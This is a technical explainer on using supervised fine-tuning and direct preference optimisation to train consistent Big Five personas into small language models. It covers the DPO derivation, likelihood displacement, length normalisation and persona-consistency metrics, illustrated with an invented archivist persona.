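# Direct preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning for consistent personas in small language models

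## Personas in small language models and how they are trained

A persona is a character, with traits and a background, that developers want a language model to express, such as a patient tutor, a figure in a game or a resident of a town in a social simulation. Developers can describe the character in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, or they can train the model further so that its responses fit the character. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and trains the model to favour the better one more strongly than a frozen copy of the model does. Both methods change the probabilities that a model assigns to pieces of text.

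### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. One standard way to build the vocabulary, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which can split into "high" and "est". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. Picking at random according to the probabilities can give different text each time, while greedy decoding always picks the most probable token and so repeats the same text.

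The probability of a whole response y, made of n tokens, after a prompt x is a product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.02. Longer replies have extremely small probabilities, so training methods add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

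Pretraining first sets these probabilities. The training software runs the model over real text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more probable. The text doesn't need to be labelled, and the corpora are enormous. The open model SmolLM3 was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, according to van Duijn and colleagues. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because web pages often do.

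Instruction tuning fixes most of that. It is SFT on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses, and van Duijn and colleagues consider it especially important for smaller models. Preference tuning usually follows, to adjust tone, refusals and instruction following, and DPO is a standard method for it. Persona training uses the same two steps with persona data.

The backbone, the pretrained model to which the further training is applied, has often been through all this already, so it starts with a helpful, upbeat and obliging manner. Persona training has to replace that manner and keep it from returning. Meng and Chen (2026) say that role-playing models often drift back to a generic assistant stance when the context shifts or the conversation runs long. Their study, *PsyAgent*, trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to express assigned personalities.

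Few persona projects update every parameter of the backbone. Most low-budget ones use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, about 4.2 million numbers, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (2,048 by 16, say) and A (16 by 2,048), whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold about 65,500 numbers, under 2% of the original. BA can express only a restricted family of changes to W, but that is often enough to change a model's voice or habits. Meng and Chen attach their adapters to the four projection matrices in the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. Developers can store one backbone and swap adapters.

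### What counts as small, and why anyone trains a persona into it

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of putting a language model inside a mobile game, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) treats models of roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters as the practical default for software agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough for one user, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters. A ceiling of about 8 billion is a reasonable compromise, provided that each claim is accompanied by the model's actual size, because a model of 1 billion parameters and one of 8 billion can behave very differently.

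Small models can protect privacy and save money. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models of 1 or 3 billion parameters can run on a phone, so private messages stay on the device and the provider pays for fewer servers. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper that advocates small models, estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning takes a few GPU-hours. The savings matter more for large simulations than for a single chatbot. A simulated town in which a thousand residents talk all day might otherwise be too expensive to run.

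*Less Is More* reports that a small model, given a prompt that works on a large cloud model, may wrap its answer in stray formatting, stop before finishing, or return a well-formed answer with the wrong content. These failures matter for personas because the usual personality test depends on the model returning exactly one digit.

Writing a persona into the prompt, instead of fine-tuning the model, is often the right choice. In *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on shaping the personality of models, Lambert says prompting "gets shockingly far" but calls it unstable. The lecture cites a test from the Open Character Training project, which Lambert co-authored. The researchers gave models a character and then prompted them to break out of it. Characters that existed only in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) broke easily, while fine-tuned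 ones kept expressing their traits.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *BIG5-CHAT* that personality prompts tend to borrow lines, such as "You are the life of the party", from the same questionnaires that researchers then use to test the model. A high score may show little more than that the model can match a sentence to its paraphrase. They instead used SFT and DPO to train models on dialogues modelled on how people with different personalities write. Both methods outscored prompting on two personality questionnaires.

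That is decent evidence for training over prompting. It doesn't show whether to use supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation, and the Open Character Training recipe can't show this either because it includes both.

"Training a persona" can also mean two different tasks. Open Character Training trains one fixed character into the model's weights, so that it is present in every conversation. Meng and Chen train a model to express whatever personality it is assigned, and the trained model still receives a description of the persona in its prompt. This second task is closer to teaching someone to act than to changing who they are, and a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

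### The Big Five and the IPIP-NEO-120

To judge whether a model expresses a personality, most researchers define personality using the Big Five, the trait model with the strongest support in personality psychology. Its traits are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and each affects how people use language. Li and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that extraverts use more social words and positive-emotion words, conscientious people write more about achievement, and people high in neuroticism often express negative emotion.

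Each trait is broad, so psychologists divide it into six facets. Extraversion covers friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking and cheerfulness. Conscientiousness covers self-efficacy, orderliness, dutifulness, achievement-striving, self-discipline and cautiousness. *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (Johnson, 2014) describes the IPIP-NEO-120, a free questionnaire developed from a 300-item version. It has four short statements for each of the thirty facets, and people rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. Each trait therefore has 24 items and a raw total between 24 and 120, which a scorer converts into a percentile by comparing it with other people's totals.

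A model answers the questionnaire one item at a time. In Meng and Chen's procedure, the model first writes a paragraph of self-description from a target profile, without naming any trait or number. That paragraph goes into the system prompt, with instructions to answer as this person and to return a single digit from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The item follows, for example "Take charge", which belongs to the assertiveness facet of extraversion. A model with a quiet persona might return 2, which a script extracts and records.

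The scorer reverses some items. For "Wait for others to lead the way", it subtracts the answer from 6, so a 4 counts as 2 towards extraversion. If the script finds no usable digit, it records a neutral 3. Before any persona training, this happened on 1.29% of items for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.40% for the 3-billion-parameter model. These rates are low, but a model that never produced a digit would be scored as if it had answered 3 to every item.

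Under greedy decoding, a rating of 2 means that "2" was the most probable next token after that description and that item. A model can produce this rating by reading comprehension. If the description mentions standing at the back of the room, a low rating for "Take charge" follows, regardless of what the model would write if given the chance to take charge. Meng and Chen call their score an operational proxy and not a clinical measure. Johnson judged the facet scales reliable enough for research with human respondents, but probably not for important decisions about individuals. The conversion to percentiles is also odd because it compares every persona with the norms for 25-year-old men, regardless of the persona's age or sex.

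### One persona, one awkward request

Hanna, an example persona, is an archivist at a town museum. She is at the 20th percentile for extraversion and the 80th for conscientiousness, and unremarkable on the other three traits. At four in the afternoon, the museum's director falls ill. A hundred and fifty people have tickets for a talk at seven, and someone has to welcome them, introduce the speaker and manage the questions. Hanna put the programme together and is the only member of staff who knows it, so the director asks her to lead the evening.

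A reply consistent with her traits might be: "I'd honestly be happier at the back of the room. Send me your notes now and I'll have the introduction written by six." Her reluctance to be in the spotlight fits low extraversion, and asking for the notes and setting a deadline fit high conscientiousness. Hanna most plausibly accepts, writes a short introduction, tests the microphone, and asks the speaker to take questions directly. She won't enjoy it, but a person who keeps promises and carries out plans (both are items on the questionnaire) wouldn't send a full audience home because she dislikes crowds.

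A model can match a persona's voice without making the choices that persona would make, or the reverse. It might write, in Hanna's voice, that crowds tire her and that she likes things in order, but then have her walk on stage with no preparation to see what comes to her, which she wouldn't do. Or it might open with "Absolutely, I'd love to, nothing beats a packed room!", which doesn't sound like her, and then give the sensible plan she would choose, with a script and a sound check.

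The second failure is that an instruction-tuned model can match Hanna's decision simply because it agrees to most requests. Only a companion case in which she should refuse would reveal this. For example, if a colleague who loves hosting were free that evening, the right choice for her might be to hand over the job with a page of careful notes. A test of decisions therefore depends on how fully its author has specified the situation.

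A model can match Hanna's voice without matching her choices, because the two may depend on different tokens. In a forty-token reply, two or three tokens may determine the choice, while the rest convey the voice. Training that makes the text as a whole more like Hanna's can therefore improve most of the reply and leave those few tokens unchanged.

The questionnaire counts "Take charge" towards extraversion, which could make its score for Hanna misleading. *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality* (Kajonius and Johnson, 2019) analysed answers from 320,128 people and found that the assertiveness facet had a loading, a measure of how strongly a facet goes with a trait, of 0.53 on conscientiousness and only 0.25 on extraversion. Activity level showed the same pattern. Those two facets supply 8 of the 24 extraversion items. A model that answered them as a dutiful organiser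 would, with 4s where a shy person gives 2s, would add 16 points to Hanna's extraversion total, a sixth of the whole range. The scorer would count that as a miss, even though someone who knew a real Hanna might call it a good likeness.

Code can't score Hanna's reply to the director as easily as it scores digits, so researchers often give the reply, the persona and a grading rubric to a second language model, called an LLM judge, which grades the reply. Meng and Chen use a 70-billion-parameter judge for their role-play tests, and they acknowledge that keeping the same judge throughout doesn't remove its biases.

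Suppose a developer has a small backbone and a set of good Hanna replies, and can pair each reply with a bad one. SFT uses only the good replies, while DPO uses the pairs. Does DPO work better than SFT, or add anything when applied after it? The answer may depend on what the bad replies get wrong, since a pair that differs only in voice gives the model little training signal to change its choices. Does the training improve the questionnaire score, the voice in conversation, or the decision? Model size may also matter. A 1-billion-parameter model that barely holds a character has more room to improve than an 8-billion-parameter model that already does so fairly well, but it may have less capacity to learn what separates good replies from bad ones.

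## How supervised fine-tuning and DPO change a model

DPO widens the gap between a good reply and a bad one, but the good reply can become less probable even as the gap grows. Most problems with DPO stem from this, and comparing its loss function with that of SFT shows why.

### What SFT does to each token

For a prompt x and an example response y of n tokens, the SFT loss is

L_SFT = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

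where π is the probability the model assigns and log is the natural logarithm. The bracket is the log-probability of the whole response, so lowering the loss makes the response more likely. Only response tokens count. Meng and Chen, for instance, mask everything before the marker that opens the response. They also divide the sum by n, so that a long example weighs no more than a short one.

Training uses gradient descent, which moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The effect is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores (one per vocabulary token) that the model converts into probabilities. At each position, the gradient pushes the correct token's logit up by 1 − p, where p is its current probability, and pushes every other token's logit down by that token's probability.

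Suppose Hanna's reply to the museum director opens with "I'd", and the backbone gives "I'd" a probability of 0.1, "Absolutely" 0.6 and "Honestly" 0.2. The push on "I'd" is +0.9, on "Absolutely" −0.6 and on "Honestly" −0.2. If "I'd" already had a probability of 0.95, its push would be only +0.05. SFT therefore pushes mainly on reply tokens that the model gives a low probability, and hardly at all on those it already predicts.

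SFT pushes rival tokens down only in proportion to their current probability. It pushes down "Honestly", which would have been a good opening for Hanna, as well as "Absolutely", and nothing in the data marks "Absolutely" as the mistake. SFT also trains each position with the correct earlier tokens in place, so if the model opens with "Absolutely" in use, it is continuing a kind of text that its persona examples never covered.

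### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a problem that developers were solving with reinforcement learning. A developer collects pairs of responses, asks people which is better, and fits a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r(x, y). The developer then trains the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce high-scoring responses. Left unchecked, the policy drifts towards odd text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model:

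maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is an average over responses that the policy generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. The constant β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

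This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one average of r − β log(π / π_ref). Maximising that is the same as minimising the average of log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). The expression π_ref · exp(r/β) doesn't sum to 1 over all responses, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one and adds only a constant to the objective. What remains is the KL divergence between the policy and this new distribution, which is smallest when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore

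π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference model, reweighted towards responses with high reward. Suppose only two replies were possible. The upbeat reply has reference probability 0.6 and reward 0, and the in-character reply has reference probability 0.4 and reward 1. The best policy gives the in-character reply a probability of 0.64 when β = 1 and more than 0.999 when β = 0.1.

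Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible replies of forty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by turning the formula inside out, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

A response's reward equals β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

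The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, removes that last amount. It gives the probability that people prefer the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻ as σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Only the difference in reward matters, and β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Fitting the policy to the observed preferences then gives the DPO loss:

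L_DPO = −log σ(m), with m = β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))]

The quantity m is the margin. Training needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training.

The derivation assumes that preferences are noisy, but persona data often aren't. If people prefer one reply 73% of the time, the best-fitting margin is 1, so training has a finite target. If a script spoils a good reply to produce the rejected one, as in Meng and Chen's data, the good reply is always preferred. The best-fitting probability is then 1, which requires an infinite margin, so the loss keeps falling for as long as training runs. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, points to IPO, a variant that keeps the margin bounded by replacing the logarithm of σ with a squared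 loss.

### The gradient and beta

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) − gradient of log π(y⁻ | x)]

The term in brackets is the SFT update for the chosen response minus the SFT update for the rejected one. Each DPO step therefore trains the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, giving both updates equal weight.

The factor σ(−m) sets how much a pair counts. It is 0.73 at a margin of −1, 0.5 at 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count most and pairs with a large positive margin count little. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weight essential. They tried an older method, unlikelihood training, which raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one without any such weight. Because log-probabilities have no lower bound, this method can keep lowering the rejected one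 indefinitely. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

If the two replies begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel in the DPO loss. For example, both of Hanna's replies might open with "I'd honestly be happier at the back of the room", before she asks for the director's notes in one and improvises in the other. The gradient then comes only from the point where the replies diverge and what follows. SFT on the good reply would train the model on every token, including the shared ones. This is the best theoretical argument for using DPO to train choices, but it depends on having pairs that diverge at the choice.

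Beta (β) determines how far the log-probabilities must move to produce a given margin. A nat is a difference of 1 in natural log-probability, which is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires 10 nats of separation between the two responses, a factor of about 22,000. At β = 0.5, it requires 2 nats, a factor of 7.4. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further before the weight shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and tried values from 0.05 to 5 in an experiment on film reviews.

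### One pair, two routes to the same loss

Take one pair with β = 0.1. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected response −42. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, and training could take it to either of two places:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, and policy at the start | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 |
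| Policy A | −38 | −50 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Policy B | −45 | −57 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

For policy A, the chosen response has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 8, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1.0. For policy B, the chosen response has lost 5 nats and the rejected one has lost 15, so the margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 15) = 1.0. Both policies therefore have the same DPO loss and gradient weight.

However, policy A is about 7 times more likely than the reference to produce the chosen response, while policy B is about 150 times less likely. The SFT loss would show this difference, at 38 for A and 45 for B. A developer who watches only the DPO loss and the margin can't tell which of the two they are training, so it is worth plotting the log-probability of the chosen responses separately.

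### Likelihood displacement

Policy B shows a common pattern that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Training lowers the preference loss, but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends up lower than it started. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

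When a long reply becomes less likely, the probability it loses is trivial. A reply with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about 4 in a billion billion, so losing it frees almost nothing for other replies. But the same parameters also produce every similar reply, so many good replies may become less likely together.

Razin and colleagues studied the problem using one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed, much like in a personality questionnaire. After one round of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was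 harmless because the probability moved to other spellings, such as lower-case "yes". Earlier papers had attributed the problem to limited model capacity, interference between examples, or the SFT stage, but here it appeared with a single example, in models of 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, and in base models without the SFT stage.

Their explanation is geometric. A language model converts the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and stores a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding and that token's vector. When each response is one token, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

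An invented example with two dimensions, refusal and emphasis, shows what can go wrong. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" (3, 2) and "Yes" (−3, 0), with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1), because the two words have the same refusal value and differ only in emphasis. Moving the hidden embedding by that amount changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −2 and 0, which makes their probabilities about 0.41, 0.03 and 0.56. "No" is now about 16 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, so the loss has fallen, but the model's most likely answer has changed from "No" to "Yes".

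For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. It sums the hidden embeddings along each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score predicts displacement. The theory simplifies considerably by treating hidden embeddings as if training could set them freely, but experiments supported its prediction. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the log-probability of chosen responses fell more in the higher-scoring groups, in exactly the predicted order, and rose in the low-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the result.

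They also produced catastrophic likelihood displacement with ordinary data, when they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. The training pairs came from the models' own responses, and in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response to the loss also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

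The pair that best isolates Hanna's decision keeps the same voice and setting and changes only the choice, so its two responses may well have similar hidden embeddings. Similar wording doesn't prove that a pair will cause trouble, given the result on edit distance. But developers shouldn't assume that a minimal pair is safe without scoring it, or at least watching the chosen log-probability.

Later work broadly confirms the effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that log-probabilities fell for both chosen and rejected responses, on test data as well as on the training pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the current model implies, and lowers it otherwise. By that rule alone, the probability of a chosen response that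 wins every comparison should never fall. The most likely reason it falls in practice is that responses share the model's parameters, so a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response also lowers the probability of similar responses.

Some reported cases of displacement are milder than they sound. In *ACPO*'s (2026) experiments on models that handle images and text, standard DPO first raised the chosen response's implicit reward (β times its log-ratio to the reference) and then lowered it to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. Because the chosen responses' reward stayed positive, they remained more likely than under the reference. *ACPO* treats this as displacement, but it wouldn't meet Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares likelihoods before and after training.

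Displacement is more likely to hurt when there are few good answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, and notes that only a few responses to such problems are correct. A persona's voice is less at risk, because Hanna could word her reluctance in hundreds of ways, and if one loses probability, another can take its place. Her decision has only a handful of options and a questionnaire item has five possible digits, so probability that leaves the right answer is more likely to move to a wrong one.

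Yuan trained a model of about 4 billion parameters using DPO with an added SFT term. The term kept the chosen responses almost exactly as likely as before, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. Yuan did not train a version without the term, so the result can't be compared with plain DPO. Meng and Chen's DPO loss has no SFT term, so nothing in it directly prevents the chosen responses from becoming less likely.

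### What the frozen reference does and does not prevent

In the staged recipe, the reference is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, made before DPO begins. DPO measures each pair's margin relative to this reference, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693, whatever the model preferred beforehand. In the worked pair, the chosen response began 2 nats ahead, but this did not lower the starting loss.

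Because DPO measures change relative to the reference, the loss can also be low while the rejected reply is still the more likely one. Suppose the backbone has strong cheerful habits, and the reference gives the in-character reply a log-probability of −60 and the cheerful one −40. After training, the policy gives them −55 and −45. The chosen reply has gained 5 nats and the rejected one has lost 5, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 1.0 and the loss is again 0.313, but the cheerful reply is still about 22,000 times more likely. Razin and colleagues mention a separate study which found that DPO can fail to correct the order in which a model ranks two responses. SFT before DPO reduces the problem by bringing the in-character reply closer to being the most likely one before the reference is frozen.

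Rafailov and colleagues also start with SFT to keep the reference model close to the source of the preference data. Their recipe samples both responses from the reference model. When a dataset comes from elsewhere and no suitable SFT model exists, they recommend making one by SFT on the chosen responses.

The reference is much weaker as a limit on drift. The KL penalty in the original problem covers every possible response, but the DPO loss depends on just two responses per prompt. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same loss can be derived from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. Minimising the loss is therefore consistent with a problem in which unseen responses carry no penalty. Under this weaker penalty, if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as those in the data,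 the best policy gives every response in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and a GPT-4 model compared its summaries with those of the reference. With DPO, the model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely in each of the next three. Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, raises the effective β of a response as its probability falls, and its win rate stayed at about 51%.

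The runs used a β of 0.01, at which a margin of 1 requires a shift of 100 nats. This made drift more likely, and a run at 0.1 might have declined more slowly. But even with the reference in place throughout, training beyond the first pass left the model worse than the one it started from. The runs also used LoRA, so training only a small adapter did not prevent the decline. In practice, drift is limited mostly by the shrinking gradient weight, the learning rate and when training is stopped.

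### Length normalisation in PsyAgent

Meng and Chen change the loss in one respect. In place of the total log-probability of a response, they use the average per token:

ℓ(y | x) = log π(y | x) / |y|

where |y| is the number of tokens. Their loss is −log σ(β[ℓ(y⁺ | x) − ℓ(y⁻ | x)] − β[ℓ_ref(y⁺ | x) − ℓ_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens is meant to reduce length bias, which is a real risk with their data. One of their five methods for making a rejected response replaces the good one with "Summary:" and a text cut to 160 characters, perhaps 40 tokens. Suppose the good response has 120 tokens and training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05 nats. Under the standard loss, the chosen response gains 6 nats and the rejected one gains 2. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.4 and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.513, although the model has learned nothing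 about which response is better. If the loss uses per-token averages instead, both responses gain 0.05 and the margin stays at 0.

Averaging also changes the effect of β. If both responses in the worked pair have 40 tokens, policy A moves the chosen response's average from −1.00 to −0.95 and the rejected response's from −1.05 to −1.25. The difference is 0.25, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.025, compared with 1.0 under the standard loss. The loss is 0.681, barely below its starting value, and the gradient weight is 0.49 instead of 0.27. For two 40-token responses, using averages with β = 0.1 is the same as using totals with β = 0.0025. Matching the standard loss at β = 0.1 would require β = 4 with averages.

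With an ordinary-looking β, then, the weight hardly falls, so every pair keeps changing the model at close to half strength. A margin of 1 would need 10 nats of separation per token, or 400 over the whole response. In Yuan's experiment, which used averaged log-probabilities and β = 0.5, the margin reached about 7, or 14 nats per token. The average token of a rejected response had become about 1.2 million times less likely. Yuan trained on a compressed copy of the model, and on the uncompressed model the margin was about 3, or about 6 nats per token. Meng and Chen define β only as a positive constant that controls sharpness, and their appendix on training settings gives no value, so a reader can't work out how strongly their DPO stage was still changing the model when it ended.

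When the two responses differ in length, averaging gives more weight to each token of the shorter one. A token in a 40-token rejected response counts three times as much as a token in a 120-token chosen one. If both responses open with the same words, the updates to those words no longer cancel. The downward push from the shorter, rejected response is stronger than the upward push from the chosen one, so the shared words lose probability. Meng and Chen's truncated responses happen to avoid this because they start with the label "Summary:" and the good responses don't.

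### Two alternatives: ORPO and KL-regularised fine-tuning

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) drops the reference model and merges the two stages into one. Its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen response plus a contrast term, −log σ(z), weighted by λ. Here z is the log of the chosen response's odds divided by the rejected response's odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), with p averaged per token. If the averages are 0.4 and 0.3, the odds are 0.67 and 0.43, z is 0.44, and the contrast term is 0.50 before weighting. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares ORPO with five other objectives and writes z more simply, as the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. In either form, the SFT term penalises policy B's route, because it rises when the chosen response's log-probability falls from −40 to −45. Without a reference model, the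 contrast term also depends on which response is more probable under the model itself, so the loss stays high while the cheerful reply is still the more probable one.

KL-regularised fine-tuning uses a reference model, as DPO does, but no rejected responses. Its loss is the SFT loss plus λ times the KL divergence from the reference model. (Vennemeyer and colleagues print a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward divergence.) If the reference splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two possible next tokens and the policy moves to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence at that position is 0.23. Because the penalty is part of the loss and covers tokens that appear in no example, it limits drift more directly than DPO's reference does. Vennemeyer and colleagues found less persona drift with this method and with ORPO than with SFT or DPO. For persona training the penalty has a drawback, since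 the reference is the model whose helpful, upbeat manner the developer wants to replace. Without rejected responses, the training data also gives no more information than in SFT about which of Hanna's possible answers would be out of character.

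## Trait consistency and how it is measured

Researchers call a persona consistent when its traits are close to the assigned levels, when its traits stay the same from one question or turn to the next, or when it differs reliably from other personas. A persona can have one of these properties without the others, so training for consistency may improve only the one researchers measure.

A model that answers everything as a cheerful, orderly helper, whatever persona it receives, is consistent, but its Hanna is too outgoing and has the same personality as its rock singer. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, found something similar in five models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model personas defined by a personality, an occupation, a mood or a political stance, and collected survey answers, essays, social media posts and chats. They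 then labelled the traits in each response and computed the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. All five models showed more consistent personality traits when the persona specified just an occupation than when it specified a personality. For Llama-3.2-3B, the entropy was 0.31 with an occupation and 0.42 with a personality.

An average score close to the target can also hide inconsistency between sentences. A persona who is neither introverted nor extraverted might crave company in one sentence and solitude in the next, so that the average is on target although no single sentence is. A model could also keep personas as distinct as intended but miss every target. If three personas had target extraversion levels of 20, 40 and 60, and the model produced 50, 70 and 90, the gaps between them would be correct but each level would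 be 30 points too high.

### ProfileAcc and the model that ignores its persona

Meng and Chen measure closeness. For each Big Five trait, they compare a target percentile t with the percentile p that the model's questionnaire answers produce. The mean absolute error is

MAE = (|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + … + |p₅ − t₅|) / 5

and their main score, ProfileAcc, is 100 − MAE. They also report cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of the two profiles and ignores their overall height:

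cos(p, t) = (p₁t₁ + … + p₅t₅) / (√(p₁² + … + p₅²) × √(t₁² + … + t₅²))

Here is an invented result for Hanna:

| Trait | Target | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Conscientiousness | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Extraversion | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Agreeableness | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Neuroticism | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The errors add up to 65, so the MAE is 13 and ProfileAcc is 87. The cosine similarity is 0.97. Both scores look good, although Hanna's extraversion, the trait that makes the director's request awkward for her, is 25 points too high. A model that had no information about Hanna and returned 50 for every trait would have errors of 10, 30, 30, 10 and 10, giving a ProfileAcc of 82 and a cosine similarity of 0.93.

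Meng and Chen draw each target from 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with all combinations equally likely. We can calculate from their definitions what a model that ignores its persona would score, although they did not publish these figures. If the model always returns 50, the six possible errors are 50, 30, 10, 10, 30 and 50, which average 30, so ProfileAcc is 70. If it always returns 0 or always returns 100, the errors average 50 and ProfileAcc is 50. The cosine similarity between a random target and a profile with the same score for every trait averages about 0.84, whatever that score is, except at 0, where it is undefined. The average is this high because percentiles are never negative, so any two profiles point in broadly the same direction.

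The table compares these calculated scores with those Meng and Chen measured for their two backbones before any persona training. It includes root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

| Model | MAE | ProfileAcc | Root mean squared error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 50 | 30 | 70 | 33.5 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.75 | 71.25 | 33.52 | 0.84 |
| Always returns 100 | 50 | 50 | 59.0 | 0.84 |
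| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.88 | 50.12 | 58.72 | 0.84 |

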